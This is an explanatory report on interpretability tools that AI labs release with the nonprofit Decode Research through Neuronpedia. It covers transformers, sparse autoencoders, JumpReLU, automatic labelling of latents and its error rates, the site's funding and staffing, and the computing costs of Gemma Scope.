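# Open interpretability tools released by AI labs with nonprofit partners

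## What is released, and by whom

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a trained model. A language model learns its computations from large amounts of text instead of being programmed by hand, so even its developers often cannot say why it gave a particular answer. Since July 2024, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have each published interpretability tools with Decode Research, a small nonprofit that runs the website Neuronpedia. Typically, the lab supplies a method or a set of trained files, and Decode supplies a site where anyone can use them.

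### How a transformer processes a token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers. This vector is the starting state of the token's residual stream. It then passes through a stack of layers, a dozen in a very small model and eighty in a model such as Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each layer has two components, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Each component reads the stream and adds its result back in. If x is the vector for one token, and one leaves out some rescaling steps, a layer does the following:

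x → x + attention(x, earlier tokens)

x → x + MLP(x)

Only attention moves information between tokens. An attention head computes three shorter vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and the earlier ones, turns the match scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values using those weights. A layer runs several heads in parallel. The MLP works on one token at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. The numbers between the nonlinear function and the second matrix are the neurons. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores give the probabilities for the next token.

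The matrices hold the model's weights, which stay fixed once training ends. The numbers the model computes from them, called activations, change with every input. Below, "an activation" means the list of numbers at one layer for one token.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), by Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a complete small circuit that closes a quoted string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The first MLP writes two numbers into the residual stream of the opening mark, one that amounts to "this is a quote" and one that records which kind. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first number as its key and the second as its value. Later tokens attend to that key and copy the value, and the model predicts the right closing mark. The circuit is far less tangled than those in ordinary models because Gao and colleagues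 trained the model so that most of its weights are zero.

### Reading activations and changing them

Researchers use "feature" for a concept that a model represents internally, and early on they hoped to find one feature per neuron. But neurons are active for many unrelated features, as Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) explains. The usual explanation is superposition, which Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes as the hypothesis that models represent more features than they have dimensions. This is possible because a space of many dimensions has room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions, and because only a few features are active at once.

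Much of the work in this report starts from that picture. A sparse autoencoder, for instance, is a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, which researchers hope match features better than neurons do. The case against neurons is now less settled. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, reports that MLP neurons give as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders do, and traces circuits directly on neurons.

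Some older techniques, such as probes, don't need an autoencoder. A probe is a small classifier that takes an activation as input and predicts some property of the text, such as whether a statement is true. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each number in the activation by a learned weight, add up the results and compare the sum with a threshold. If a probe predicts accurately, the activation contains the information, but the model may not use it.

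Steering is an intervention that alters a model's activations while it runs. The simplest way is to replace an activation a with a + αv, where v is the direction for some concept and α sets the strength. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) opens with an example in which a model is asked about its preferences. The model answers that as a language model it has none, but with a set of "pirate" features switched on, it answers that it enjoys plundering.

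In ablation, the researcher sets some part of the model to zero, or to its average value, and measures how much the output changes. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes a project in which Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim ablate single weights of the OpenAI model above. They compare the model's predictions with and without each weight using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They then look at the texts on which the difference is large and ask whether a short Python function could have predicted them.

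### Why outsiders need open weights

All of this requires access to the model's intermediate computations. A company that sells the use of a model over the internet normally sends back text, perhaps with the probabilities of a few candidate tokens, and nothing from the layers in between. Someone who has the weights can run the model on their own hardware and copy or overwrite the activations at any layer. They can also compute how sensitive the output is to each activation, which several of the tools described later depend on. A model whose weights anyone can download is called open-weight. The open-weight families that recur in this work are Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. OpenAI also released an open-weight language model in August 2025, which Fortune (2025) reported was its first since GPT-2.

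Anthropic does not publish the weights of its Claude models, so its staff can apply a new method to Claude, but the tools they release have to run on other companies' models. For example, natural language autoencoders (NLAs) turn an activation into a passage of English. The main findings in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) concern Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, but the download contains training code and trained autoencoders for open models. Neuronpedia has two, for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B (Lin and Chanin, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). Outsiders can test the method on those models but cannot reproduce Anthropic's findings about Claude.

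### The organisations

At Google DeepMind, the Language Model Interpretability team does this work. Eight people built the first Gemma Scope, with two advisers. In their announcement, they thank Johnny Lin, Joseph Bloom and Curt Tigges of Neuronpedia for help with the interactive demo.

Anthropic employs interpretability researchers and also runs the Anthropic Fellows program, whose participants do research projects with mentors from the company. Some of its co-releases began in that program, including the Assistant Axis, a direction in a model's activations that tracks how far the model is behaving as its usual helpful assistant. Anthropic credits that work to the Fellows program and to MATS, a separate training program for AI safety researchers. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) lists Christina Lu under MATS, the Fellows program and Oxford, and three of the four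 co-authors under Anthropic.

OpenAI has played a smaller but early role. Lin, a former Apple engineer who had founded a privacy startup, started Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference work on the neurons of GPT-2 Small, using data and code from OpenAI's Superalignment team (Lin, 2025, *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*). For a while the site was a game in which players explained neurons. They wrote more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. In early 2024, at Bloom's direction, Neuronpedia dropped the game and began serving researchers. Lin made its code open source in March 2025.

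Decode Research is the organisation behind both Neuronpedia and SAELens, a code library for training sparse autoencoders. It operates under the nonprofit status of Ashgro Inc, which Decode's fundraising page lists as its host. Ashgro is a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives donations on behalf of projects without a charity of their own. According to Ashgro's *We help AI safety projects focus on AI safety*, projects use this arrangement because some grantmakers will only pay public charities, and setting one up is slow and expensive. Cause IQ's *Program areas at Ashgro* dates Ashgro to 2022 and lists it as able to receive tax-deductible donations in the United States. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant records show $133,000 for Decode Research in 2024, with Ashgro as the receiving charity.

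Decode is also small enough that one person leaving matters. Tigges was its science lead in May 2025. A funder later commented on Manifund, a site where donors back charitable projects, regretting that Tigges, whom they saw as the main person there with a research background, had left. The funder welcomed the arrival of David Chanin, who now develops SAELens. Neuronpedia lists among its supporters Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund, AISTOF, Manifund and Anthropic, whose tools the site also presents.

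### Who did what on the circuit tracer

The circuit tracer, released in May 2025, shows how the parties usually divide the work. For a single prompt, it draws an attribution graph, a diagram of which internal components influenced other components and the output. Anthropic had developed the method for its own models. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Anthropic Fellows Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the library that applies it to open-weight models, with Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey as their mentors. Decode Research built the interface on Neuronpedia, where visitors can generate a graph from their own prompt, annotate it and share it.

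The library also needs transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to imitate a model's MLPs, to draw a graph. For Gemma 2 2B, it used transcoders from Gemma Scope, a project of Anthropic's competitor Google DeepMind. A user who traces a prompt on that model is therefore applying Anthropic's method to Google's model and transcoders, on a nonprofit's website. This only works because each party published its part in a form the others could load.

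Outsiders have since contributed to the code. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) credits version 0.3.1 to Hanna, Chanin at Decode, and Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman, a developer of the separate library nnsight. That version can handle any model in the widely used Transformers format if the user has transcoders for the model and writes a short mapping of its parts. A few months later Hanna and Zheng Zhao added support for a type of transcoder that Zhao and colleagues had trained at Meta.

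### The releases

Releases came faster in 2026. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) describes the June release on Neuronpedia of HeadVis, Anthropic's viewer for attention heads, with pages for more than 36,000 heads. The Jacobian lens, which shows which words an activation in a middle layer makes the model more likely to produce, followed in July. Within days, Neuronpedia offered ready-made lenses for 36 models. They are available on Hugging Face, the main public site for model files, under the permissive MIT licence. OpenAI itself posts the weights of its sparse model, on a page titled *OpenAI's Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*, and Decode added a way to browse the model.

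The partner is Decode Research in every row of the table, mostly under the name Neuronpedia.

| Date | Release | Lab | Partner's part | Model studied | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Gemma Scope | Google DeepMind | Interactive demo | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | More than 400 sparse autoencoders; Mishax, a code tool |
| May 2025 | Circuit tracer | Anthropic, through its Fellows | Graph interface | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B | Code library and example notebook |
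| December 2025 | Gemma Scope 2 | Google DeepMind | Demo, search, pages for each latent | Ten Gemma 3 models, 270M to 27B | Sparse autoencoders and transcoders |
| January 2026 | Assistant Axis | Anthropic, through its Fellows and MATS | Demo on Llama 3.3 70B | Several open-weight models | Code |
| April 2026 | Weight-sparse transformer | OpenAI | Visualizer, automatic labels, simplified dataset | OpenAI's own small model of Python code | Model weights and code to run them |
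| May 2026 | Natural language autoencoders | Anthropic | Demo and programming interface | Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B on the site | Training code; trained NLAs for several open models |
| June 2026 | HeadVis | Anthropic | Viewer and search by type of head | 37 open-weight models | Metrics and example texts for each head |
| July 2026 | Jacobian lens | Anthropic | Interface | 36 open-weight models, up to Llama 70B | Fitting library; ready-made lenses |

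Five of the eight releases are Anthropic's, and none of the five includes a Claude model to study. Google DeepMind and OpenAI released tools for their own models, but not for their flagship products. Gemma is Google's line of lightweight open models, and the OpenAI model in the table handles only simplified Python.

OpenAI's paper appeared in November 2025, and Decode's visualizer for it followed in April 2026. Lin and colleagues warned in the visualizer's release that they had not fully validated the work and that researchers should be cautious about relying on it. The weights of Gemma Scope 2 were final by late January 2026, but Decode was still uploading pages and labels for some of the models and expected to finish in mid-February.

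Neuronpedia also hosts much work that involves none of these three labs, including autoencoders from Alibaba, the interpretability company Goodfire and the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University. The newest post on the site's blog, *The Residual Stream*, is from October 2026 and announces an improved Jacobian lens and a project from the MIT Media Lab.

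## How Neuronpedia turns model files into a public tool

A sparse autoencoder is published as a file of numbers. One that Google DeepMind released for Gemma 3 27B reads the residual stream after layer 53 and has about 262,000 learned directions, called latents. The file identifies each latent only by an index, such as 46012, and doesn't show what the latent responds to or whether that is anything a person would recognise. To find out, Decode Research runs text through the model and publishes the results on Neuronpedia, with one page for each latent.

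### From weights to a labelled page

According to Neuronpedia's page for latent 46012, the text for this autoencoder consists of 238,145 prompts of 512 tokens each, or about 122 million tokens. It all comes from two public collections of chat conversations, LMSYS and OASST1. Gemma computes an activation for every token, and the autoencoder turns it into latent values, nearly all of them zero. Decode records where each latent fires and how strongly, and stores the passages with the highest values. A latent's density is the share of tokens on which it fires. Latent 46012 fires on about 21,000 tokens, a density of 0.017%.

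The amount of text matters for rare latents. For the first Gemma Scope, a typical Neuronpedia page drew on 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens, or only about 3 million tokens, from the Pile, a large mixed collection of English text and code. A latent with a density of 0.004%, such as one that Neuronpedia labels "the concept of drift", would fire about 130 times in that sample and nearly 5,000 times in the newer sample.

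Decode also lists the output tokens that each latent promotes. A latent is a direction in the residual stream, so multiplying it by the model's last matrix gives a score for every token. The latent makes the highest-scoring tokens more likely, if one ignores what the remaining layers do to the signal. For latent 46012, the top token is the letter j, followed closely by Arabic, Hindi and Thai letters for similar sounds. The tokens it suppresses most include "Jaguar", "Jade" and "Jasper", so it seems to favour the bare letter over words that begin with it.

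Next, a language model writes the automatic label. Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general* describes the prompt for Gemma Scope 2, which contains the tokens on which the latent fires most strongly, the tokens right after them, the ten output tokens the latent promotes most, and 24 tokens of text around each peak. The model must answer with a short phrase and leave out padding such as "words related to". For latent 46012, Google's small model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote "for and let loops with j".

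That label may be too narrow. JavaScript loops often begin with "for" and "let", and programmers commonly name the counter j, so these loops probably make up most of the strongest examples. But the promoted tokens include Arabic and Thai letters, which have no role in such loops. "The letter j" would fit those tokens better, though only tests on other text could show which label is right.

Decode can also score a label. One test, from the research group EleutherAI, gives a second language model the label and a passage with some tokens highlighted, and asks whether the latent fires on those tokens. According to Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz*, the test uses 100 passages where the latent does fire, ten from each of ten bands of strength, and 100 where it does not and the highlighting is random. The score is

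(TP/P + TN/N) / 2

where TP/P is the share of real passages that the judge accepts and TN/N is the share of false ones that it rejects. A judge that accepts 80 of the real passages and 30 of the false ones produces a score of 0.75. One that accepts everything produces 0.5, so a score near one half means the label was no help. Including the weaker bands makes the test harder, because a label can fit a latent's strongest examples and fail on the rest. The site's older method, which uses OpenAI's code, has a model predict the activations from the label and compares them with the real ones on the strongest known texts. The page for latent 46012 has no score of either type.

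The finished page's address combines the model's name, the source and the latent's index. The source here is "53-gemmascope-2-res-262k", which gives the layer, the release, the place in the model (the residual stream) and the number of latents. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* explains that visitors can vote on a label, write their own, leave comments and add the latent to a list. The layout comes from Anthropic, which had released similar pages for its own autoencoders. Callum McDougall reproduced them in an open library, SAE Vis, which Neuronpedia adopted, according to the 2024 launch post, *Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research*.

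### Searching, testing and steering

A visitor can search for latents in two ways. One search compares the meaning of a query with the latents' labels, so it works only where the labels are good. The other runs the visitor's text through the model and returns the latents that fire most strongly, whatever their labels.

Each page also has a box where visitors can type text and see where the latent fires. According to the launch post, the site includes this feature because the strongest examples can mislead. To test the label on latent 46012, a visitor could enter a loop whose counter is i, then a sentence about the letter j that contains no code.

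To steer a model, a visitor picks one or more latents, or supplies another vector, and sets how strongly to add them while the model generates text. The site saves the results of steering and of text searches so that it can show them again without using a GPU. Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* says that other people cannot browse these results unless the visitor shares a link.

Programs can use the same functions through an API, and a Python library identifies each latent by the three parts of its page address. Lin (2025) reported in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* that traffic reached a record 100,000 calls a day in June 2025. Decode limits how often each account can call the service, but raises the limit for free for researchers who ask. Large models have tighter limits. When Llama 3.3 70B became available in November 2025, a single request could hold four prompts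 of at most 256 tokens.

A bulk export works better for a study that needs every label in a layer. In *API and Exports*, Neuronpedia offers ready-made files for some autoencoders, partly to reduce server load, and promises others by email, usually within 48 hours. Some researchers train new models on the labels, and any mistakes in the labels carry over to those models.

### How labels go wrong

One latent near the start of Gemma 3 27B has four labels on Neuronpedia. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite labeled it "oakland". A user then had Claude Haiku 4.5 label it with three other prompts, which produced "Oak", "words starting with O" and a longer phrase about proper nouns, particularly place names. The latent's density rounds to 0.000%, so it fired on at most about 600 of the 122 million tokens. A latent for proper nouns, or for words starting with O, would fire far more often. The labels "oakland" and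 "Oak" are therefore more plausible, but none of the four has a score.

The prompt determines which evidence the labelling model gets. Until 2025, Neuronpedia mainly used a prompt based on OpenAI's, which included the strongest examples but not the promoted tokens. It worked badly for latents that predict the next token. In one case Lin describes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model, labelled such a latent "citation numbers". Lin's new prompt included the promoted tokens and listed the tokens that followed each peak. In this case the tokens after the peaks were all the number 8, and the new label was "say 8". The promoted tokens didn't help there, but in another case they were all cities, and the label changed from a muddled one about locations, politics and code to "cities". Lin says the new prompt might miss patterns that run over long passages, though at the time Lin had found no example.

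Cheap labelling models cause other errors. One recent label that Neuronpedia displays for the Gemma Scope 2 prompt consists of Flash-Lite's rambling reasoning, cut off before it reached an answer. Another, for a latent that fired on a passage about non-monogamy, is just "M". Some latents have no label on Neuronpedia, including one that promotes minus signs and a fragment of "sqrt" and so probably concerns mathematics.

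The choice of text can mislead even a careful reader about what a neuron or latent responds to. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) studied an older Google language model. On one dataset, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 suggested that it responded to song titles, but on a second dataset the same neuron's top sentences shared a different pattern. The paper recommends checking against several datasets. Gemma Scope 2's pages rely on chat conversations, so a latent that responds mostly to legal filings or novels may appear there with whatever chat text activated it most.

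Several of these problems arose at once with OpenAI's small weight-sparse model, which handles only Python. Lin and colleagues report that the existing prompts produced labels such as "snippets of code", which fit every neuron in a code-only model and so distinguished none of them. Decode wrote a new prompt for Python, which gave labels like "for loop and its iterable". Ordinary Python datasets are also full of comments, names and strings with words that were not in this model's training data, and the top examples made no sense until Decode removed or replaced them. The model's neurons are meaningful at both negative and positive values. One responds to the function "sorted" in one direction and to the keyword "for" in the other, so Decode labels the two directions separately.

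The best available figure for how often Neuronpedia's labels fail on Gemma Scope 2 comes from *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which checked the labels for use as training data. The paper sampled 200 random latents from one autoencoder at layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B and reviewed their top examples by hand. It found no coherent pattern for 155 of the latents. Of the other 45, 23 (11.5% of the sample) had an accurate label and 22 did not.

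No short phrase can describe examples with nothing in common, so the 155 are not mainly a labelling failure. The fairer figure for labelling is 23 out of 45, about half. The audit covers one autoencoder and depends on the researchers' judgement of what counts as coherent. They also noticed that the usable latents were concentrated at low index numbers, so browsing from the start of the list gives a better impression than a random sample would.

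Correct labels can also be too vague to tell latents apart. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examined 722 latents that human experts had labelled for an earlier study, drawn from Gemma 2 2B and the small model Pythia 70M. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82% of the latents shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 latents. These experts had seen the activation patterns, so a better labelling model would not solve the problem. Two latents with the same label may fire on different plural nouns or affect the output differently, and a reader who sees only the labels will miss these differences.

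In November 2025, Decode redid many of its labels for the first Gemma Scope with a new general prompt, according to Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*. Because labels can change, a paper that quotes one should also give the prompt and the labelling model, which the site shows beside the label.

### The software underneath

SAELens, Decode's training library, can also load autoencoders that others have trained and generate artificial data. Researchers can't directly check whether an autoencoder has found a real model's true features, because nobody has a list of them. SynthSAEBench, which David Chanin added in April 2026, contains 16,000 artificial features whose directions are known, so researchers can count how many an autoencoder recovers. An autoencoder that does well on this benchmark may still do poorly on a language model, whose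 features may be arranged differently.

The site also needs software that runs the language models and lets a program read or change their activations partway through a run, at places called hook points. According to Chanin and colleagues, Neuronpedia was using nnsight, a library from the research project NDIF, for several models in January 2026, including Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 70B. Models differ in how they name and arrange their parts, so code written for one often fails on another.

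Decode has since built its own replacement, interp-engine, which it released as open source on August 31, 2026. It offers 34 hook points with the same names in every model, from GPT-2 to Gemma 4. By default it runs on vLLM, a fast engine for serving language models that on its own gives access only to the residual stream. In *Introducing: interp-engine*, Lin (2026) reports more than 40 times the throughput of the standard Transformers library on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a large Chinese model. In a demonstration with the Jacobian lens on the same model, interp-engine produced the same output about seven times faster. Throughput is the total amount of text processed over time, so the 40-fold gain matters most for a site with many users, while a single user would notice something closer to the sevenfold gain. Both figures are the developer's own measurements. Lin says the extra speed lets Neuronpedia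 host larger models and raise its usage limits.

Decode checked the engine's outputs on more than 50 models against Transformers and other interpretability engines, and published the scripts so that anyone can repeat the comparison. It found wrong outputs in several of the other engines and helped fix them. A wrong activation usually causes no error message, so a researcher could base an analysis on one without noticing. Lin doesn't name the engines or the faults in the post, and it is unclear whether the faults affected any published results.

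### A small host with many dependents

When Lin open-sourced the code in March 2025, Neuronpedia held over four terabytes of data on 11 models, including more than 60 million latents and 50 million labels. Its home page now lists 40 models and more than five terabytes. Gemma Scope 2 alone added over 64 million latents. The home page still advertises search over 50 million, which is either an old figure or covers only part of the collection. The site has also returned to its original subject, neurons. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* reports 8.6 million MLP neurons in ten models, with labels from outside researchers.

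For about its first year, Neuronpedia depended on Lin's savings and working hours. In Manifund's *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, Lin asked for $250,000 to run the site for a year, including $3,000 to $5,000 a month for servers and databases. Lin was working more than 70 hours a week and did all the coding, design, support and fundraising. By February 9, 2024, earlier grants, including one for $2,500, had run out, and Lin was paying the costs personally. A grant from the Long Term Future Fund followed.

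Decode needed a separate grant to pay for the computing behind the first Gemma Scope's pages. It planned 40 million pages and had finished about a fifth when it applied. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, the lab that made the autoencoders, suggested the application and expected to fund at least part of it through Manifund, according to Manifund's *Decode Research compute for generating dashboards*. Lin at first left out details for fear that Google DeepMind might not want them public, then added them when another funder asked for more transparency.

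Anthropic is one of the site's supporters, which raises a similar question. Decode presents and labels Anthropic's tools to the public, and this support gives it little incentive to dwell on their faults. But Decode put a warning on OpenAI's release, and it hosts AxBench, a Stanford benchmark whose title states that simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders at steering.

Staffing is a more immediate risk. According to the site's terms, last updated in January 2025, Lin is its primary contributor, it comes with no warranty and there are no plans to make money from it. Lin wrote that year that joint projects with researchers "don't scale well" because Decode has too few engineers, which was one reason for opening the code. By June 2025, outsiders' contributions to the code were backlogged while Decode worked on the circuit tracer. Outsiders such as Hanna still do much of the specialist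 work.

Decode's application for the Gemma Scope computing grant named three people: Lin, Joseph Bloom and Curt Tigges. By November 2026 Tigges, Decode's former science lead, was publishing from the interpretability company Goodfire. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers can study a model's own neurons without first training an autoencoder. AI agents labeled each neuron by running experiments on it. Given only the label, a judge model could distinguish passages that make the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. Goodfire publishes the results in its own neuron atlas, a public resource similar to Neuronpedia.

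If Decode closed, others could rebuild much of Neuronpedia, because the labs' weights are on Hugging Face, the site's code is open, and anyone who had downloaded the exports could load them into a copy. The live functions would be harder to replace, because someone would have to pay for GPUs large enough to run a 70-billion-parameter model on demand. Another team would have to adapt prompts, datasets and interfaces for new releases, as Decode did for the Python model. Links in published papers to latent pages would stop working unless the new host took over the old addresses.

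## Gemma Scope and its sparse autoencoders

Latent 46012 on Neuronpedia comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that Google DeepMind trained on the activations of Gemma 3 27B. Nobody chose the letter j in advance, because training adjusts a large set of directions until a few at a time are enough to rebuild each activation. The method assumes that a model uses only a few of its features at once. In Google DeepMind's example, a model uses a feature for relativity when someone asks about Einstein, but probably not when it writes about omelettes. Researchers hope that the best way to rebuild activations from a few directions is to find the features the model uses.

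### From an activation to latents and back

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation x, a list of n numbers, into M latent values f, where M is much larger than n. The decoder turns the latent values back into n numbers, x̂, which should be close to x:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Training sets the two matrices W and the two lists of constants b. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent, so x̂ is a sum of directions, each multiplied by its latent's value.

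The function σ makes most of the values zero. In Gemma Scope it is JumpReLU, which works on each latent separately. The encoder first computes a score z for the latent. If z is above the latent's own threshold θ, a positive number learned in training, the latent's value is z. Otherwise it is zero:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

Training looks for the weights and thresholds that make the following loss as small as possible on average:

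loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term is the squared error, the sum of the squared differences between x and x̂. The second is λ times the number of nonzero latents. The SAE's L0 is that number averaged over many tokens.

Suppose that activations have only three numbers and that an SAE has four latents with these directions:

- latent 1, "France": (1, 0, 0)
- latent 2, "cities": (0, 1, 0)
- latent 3, "food": (0, 0, 1)
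- latent 4, "rivers": (0, 0.6, −0.8)

In this simplified example, the encoder uses the same four directions, the constants b are zero, every threshold is 1, and λ is 0.3. The token "Paris" produces the activation (4, 2, 0.5). A latent's score is the activation multiplied by the latent's direction, number by number, and summed. The scores are 4, 2, 0.5 and, for "rivers", 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8. Only "France" and "cities" pass the threshold, so f is (4, 2, 0, 0) and the decoder returns (4, 2, 0). The squared error is 0.5² = 0.25 and the penalty for the two active latents is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, so the loss is 0.85.

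If the "food" latent also fired, the error would disappear but the penalty would rise to 0.9, making the total slightly worse. With λ at 0.1, the total is better with "food" (0.3) than without it (0.45). Lowering λ therefore gives a more exact reconstruction but more latents to read. In practice, an activation of Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers, and a typical SAE for it has 16,384 or 131,072 latents, of which perhaps 20 to 150 fire on a token.

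### Whether a latent is present, and how strongly

Earlier SAEs used a simpler function, ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. This is a problem because a latent's score is often low but still positive when the feature is absent, as *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) explains. In the example, "rivers" scores 0.8 only because its direction overlaps with that of "cities". The table compares three ways of handling the same activation.

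| Function | Latent values | Reconstruction | Squared error | Active latents | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 4, 2, 0.5, 0.8 | (4, 2.48, −0.14) | 0.64 | 4 | 1.84 |
| ReLU, all scores lowered by 1 | 3, 1, 0, 0 | (3, 1, 0) | 2.25 | 2 | 2.85 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 1 | 4, 2, 0, 0 | (4, 2, 0) | 0.25 | 2 | 0.85 |

Plain ReLU keeps two latents that don't belong. Lowering all the scores by 1 removes them, but it also weakens "France" and "cities", which makes the reconstruction worse. JumpReLU avoids this because it uses the threshold only to decide whether a latent is present, and leaves scores above it unchanged.

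The older penalty, known as L1, had a similar fault. It penalised the sum of the latent values instead of the number of active latents. If the right value for a latent is 4 and the penalty is μ per unit, training minimises (4 − v)² + μv, which is smallest at v = 4 − μ/2. The latent therefore always comes out too weak, an effect called shrinkage. An L0 penalty is the same whether the latent's value is 3 or 4, so it doesn't cause shrinkage.

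L0 is harder to train with. Training relies on computing how a small change in each parameter changes the loss, and moving the threshold from 1 to 1.01 changes nothing for "Paris", since none of its scores lies between the two. Over many tokens, though, a few scores always lie close to the threshold, so the average loss does change smoothly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues worked out the slope of this average loss. The slope depends on the difference between the error that switching the latent off would add for tokens right at the threshold and the λ it would remove from the loss. If the added error is smaller than λ, training raises the threshold, and if it is larger, training lowers it. They estimate the slope from tokens whose scores fall within a narrow window around the threshold. In Google DeepMind's experiments, too narrow a window made the estimates so noisy that the thresholds failed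 to train, and too wide a window made the reconstructions of sparse SAEs worse.

On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations at least as well as the two main alternatives, TopK and Gated SAEs, at the same L0. TopK keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring latents on every token, while JumpReLU lets the number vary. Gated SAEs, like JumpReLU SAEs, determine whether a latent is active separately from how strongly it is active, but they need an extra term in their loss. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call their method a mild improvement.

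### The 2024 release

Most earlier research had applied SAEs to tiny models or to a single layer of a larger one. Gemma Scope covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at three places in each: the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream after the MLP. The 2B model has 26 layers and the 9B model has 42, so two sizes of SAE at each place make 68 × 3 × 2 = 408, which accounts for the "more than 400" in the main release. Google DeepMind trained several versions of each with different values of λ and published more than 2,000 SAEs in all.

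The 408 SAEs have about 25 million latents in total. Six very wide SAEs, with about a million latents each, bring the total above the 30 million that Google DeepMind reports, though it expects many latents to overlap. The release also includes SAEs for three layers of Gemma 2 27B and three layers of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, and one set of transcoders. For one middle layer of each of the 2B and 9B models, it includes a series of SAEs doubling in width from 16,384 to 524,288 latents, so that researchers can study the effect of width alone.

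### What it cost

Google DeepMind ran text through Gemma, saved the activations to disk, and trained the SAEs on the saved files. Most SAEs saw 8 billion tokens. An activation in the residual stream of the 9B model has 3,584 numbers, and each number takes four bytes:

8,000,000,000 × 3,584 × 4 bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes ≈ 104 TiB

A tebibyte (TiB) is about 1.1 trillion bytes, so this agrees with Google DeepMind's figure of about 100 TiB for one place in one layer. Three places in each of 42 layers need about 13,000 TiB. The 2B model, whose activations have 2,304 numbers, adds about 5,000 TiB. The sum is roughly 18 pebibytes (PiB, 1,024 TiB each), close to the reported 17 PiB. Longer runs for the widest SAEs and the 27B model brought the total to about 20 PiB. Even so, storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically cost less than a tenth as much as computing them again once.

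Google DeepMind says Gemma Scope used over 20% of the computing OpenAI used to train GPT-3, and about 15% of the computing used to train Gemma 2 9B. A common estimate for training is six operations per parameter per token. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.15 × 10²³ operations, and a fifth of that is 6.3 × 10²². Gemma 2 9B was trained on about 8 trillion tokens, which gives about 4.3 × 10²³ operations. 15% of that is 6.5 × 10²², so the two descriptions agree. The 15% figure doesn't count the computing used to run the larger model whose predictions Gemma 2 9B learned from.

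An academic group could train one SAE on one layer, but would struggle to afford a full set. Google DeepMind says it released Gemma Scope to remove this cost barrier.

### How well the first SAEs worked

In the main test, researchers run Gemma on some text, replace the activation at one place in the model with the SAE's reconstruction, and let the remaining layers continue from there. If the reconstruction lacks something the model needs, the model's predictions get worse, and the increase in its loss measures how much worse. A second measure, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), uses only the activations. It is the reconstruction's squared error divided by the squared error from always guessing the average activation.

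Google DeepMind found that SAEs on the residual stream added more loss than those on attention or MLP outputs, even though the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was about the same. This is probably because later layers get all their input from the residual stream, while a single MLP contributes only a small part of it, so a 10% error in the MLP's output does little harm.

Results also depended on the text. The SAEs did best on formulaic mathematics problems and worst on Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings in many languages. Google DeepMind suspects this is because the training text was mostly English. The SAEs are therefore likely to miss more when researchers use them to study how Gemma handles other languages. Reconstruction error also varies with position. It is near zero on the first few tokens of a passage and rises quickly after them.

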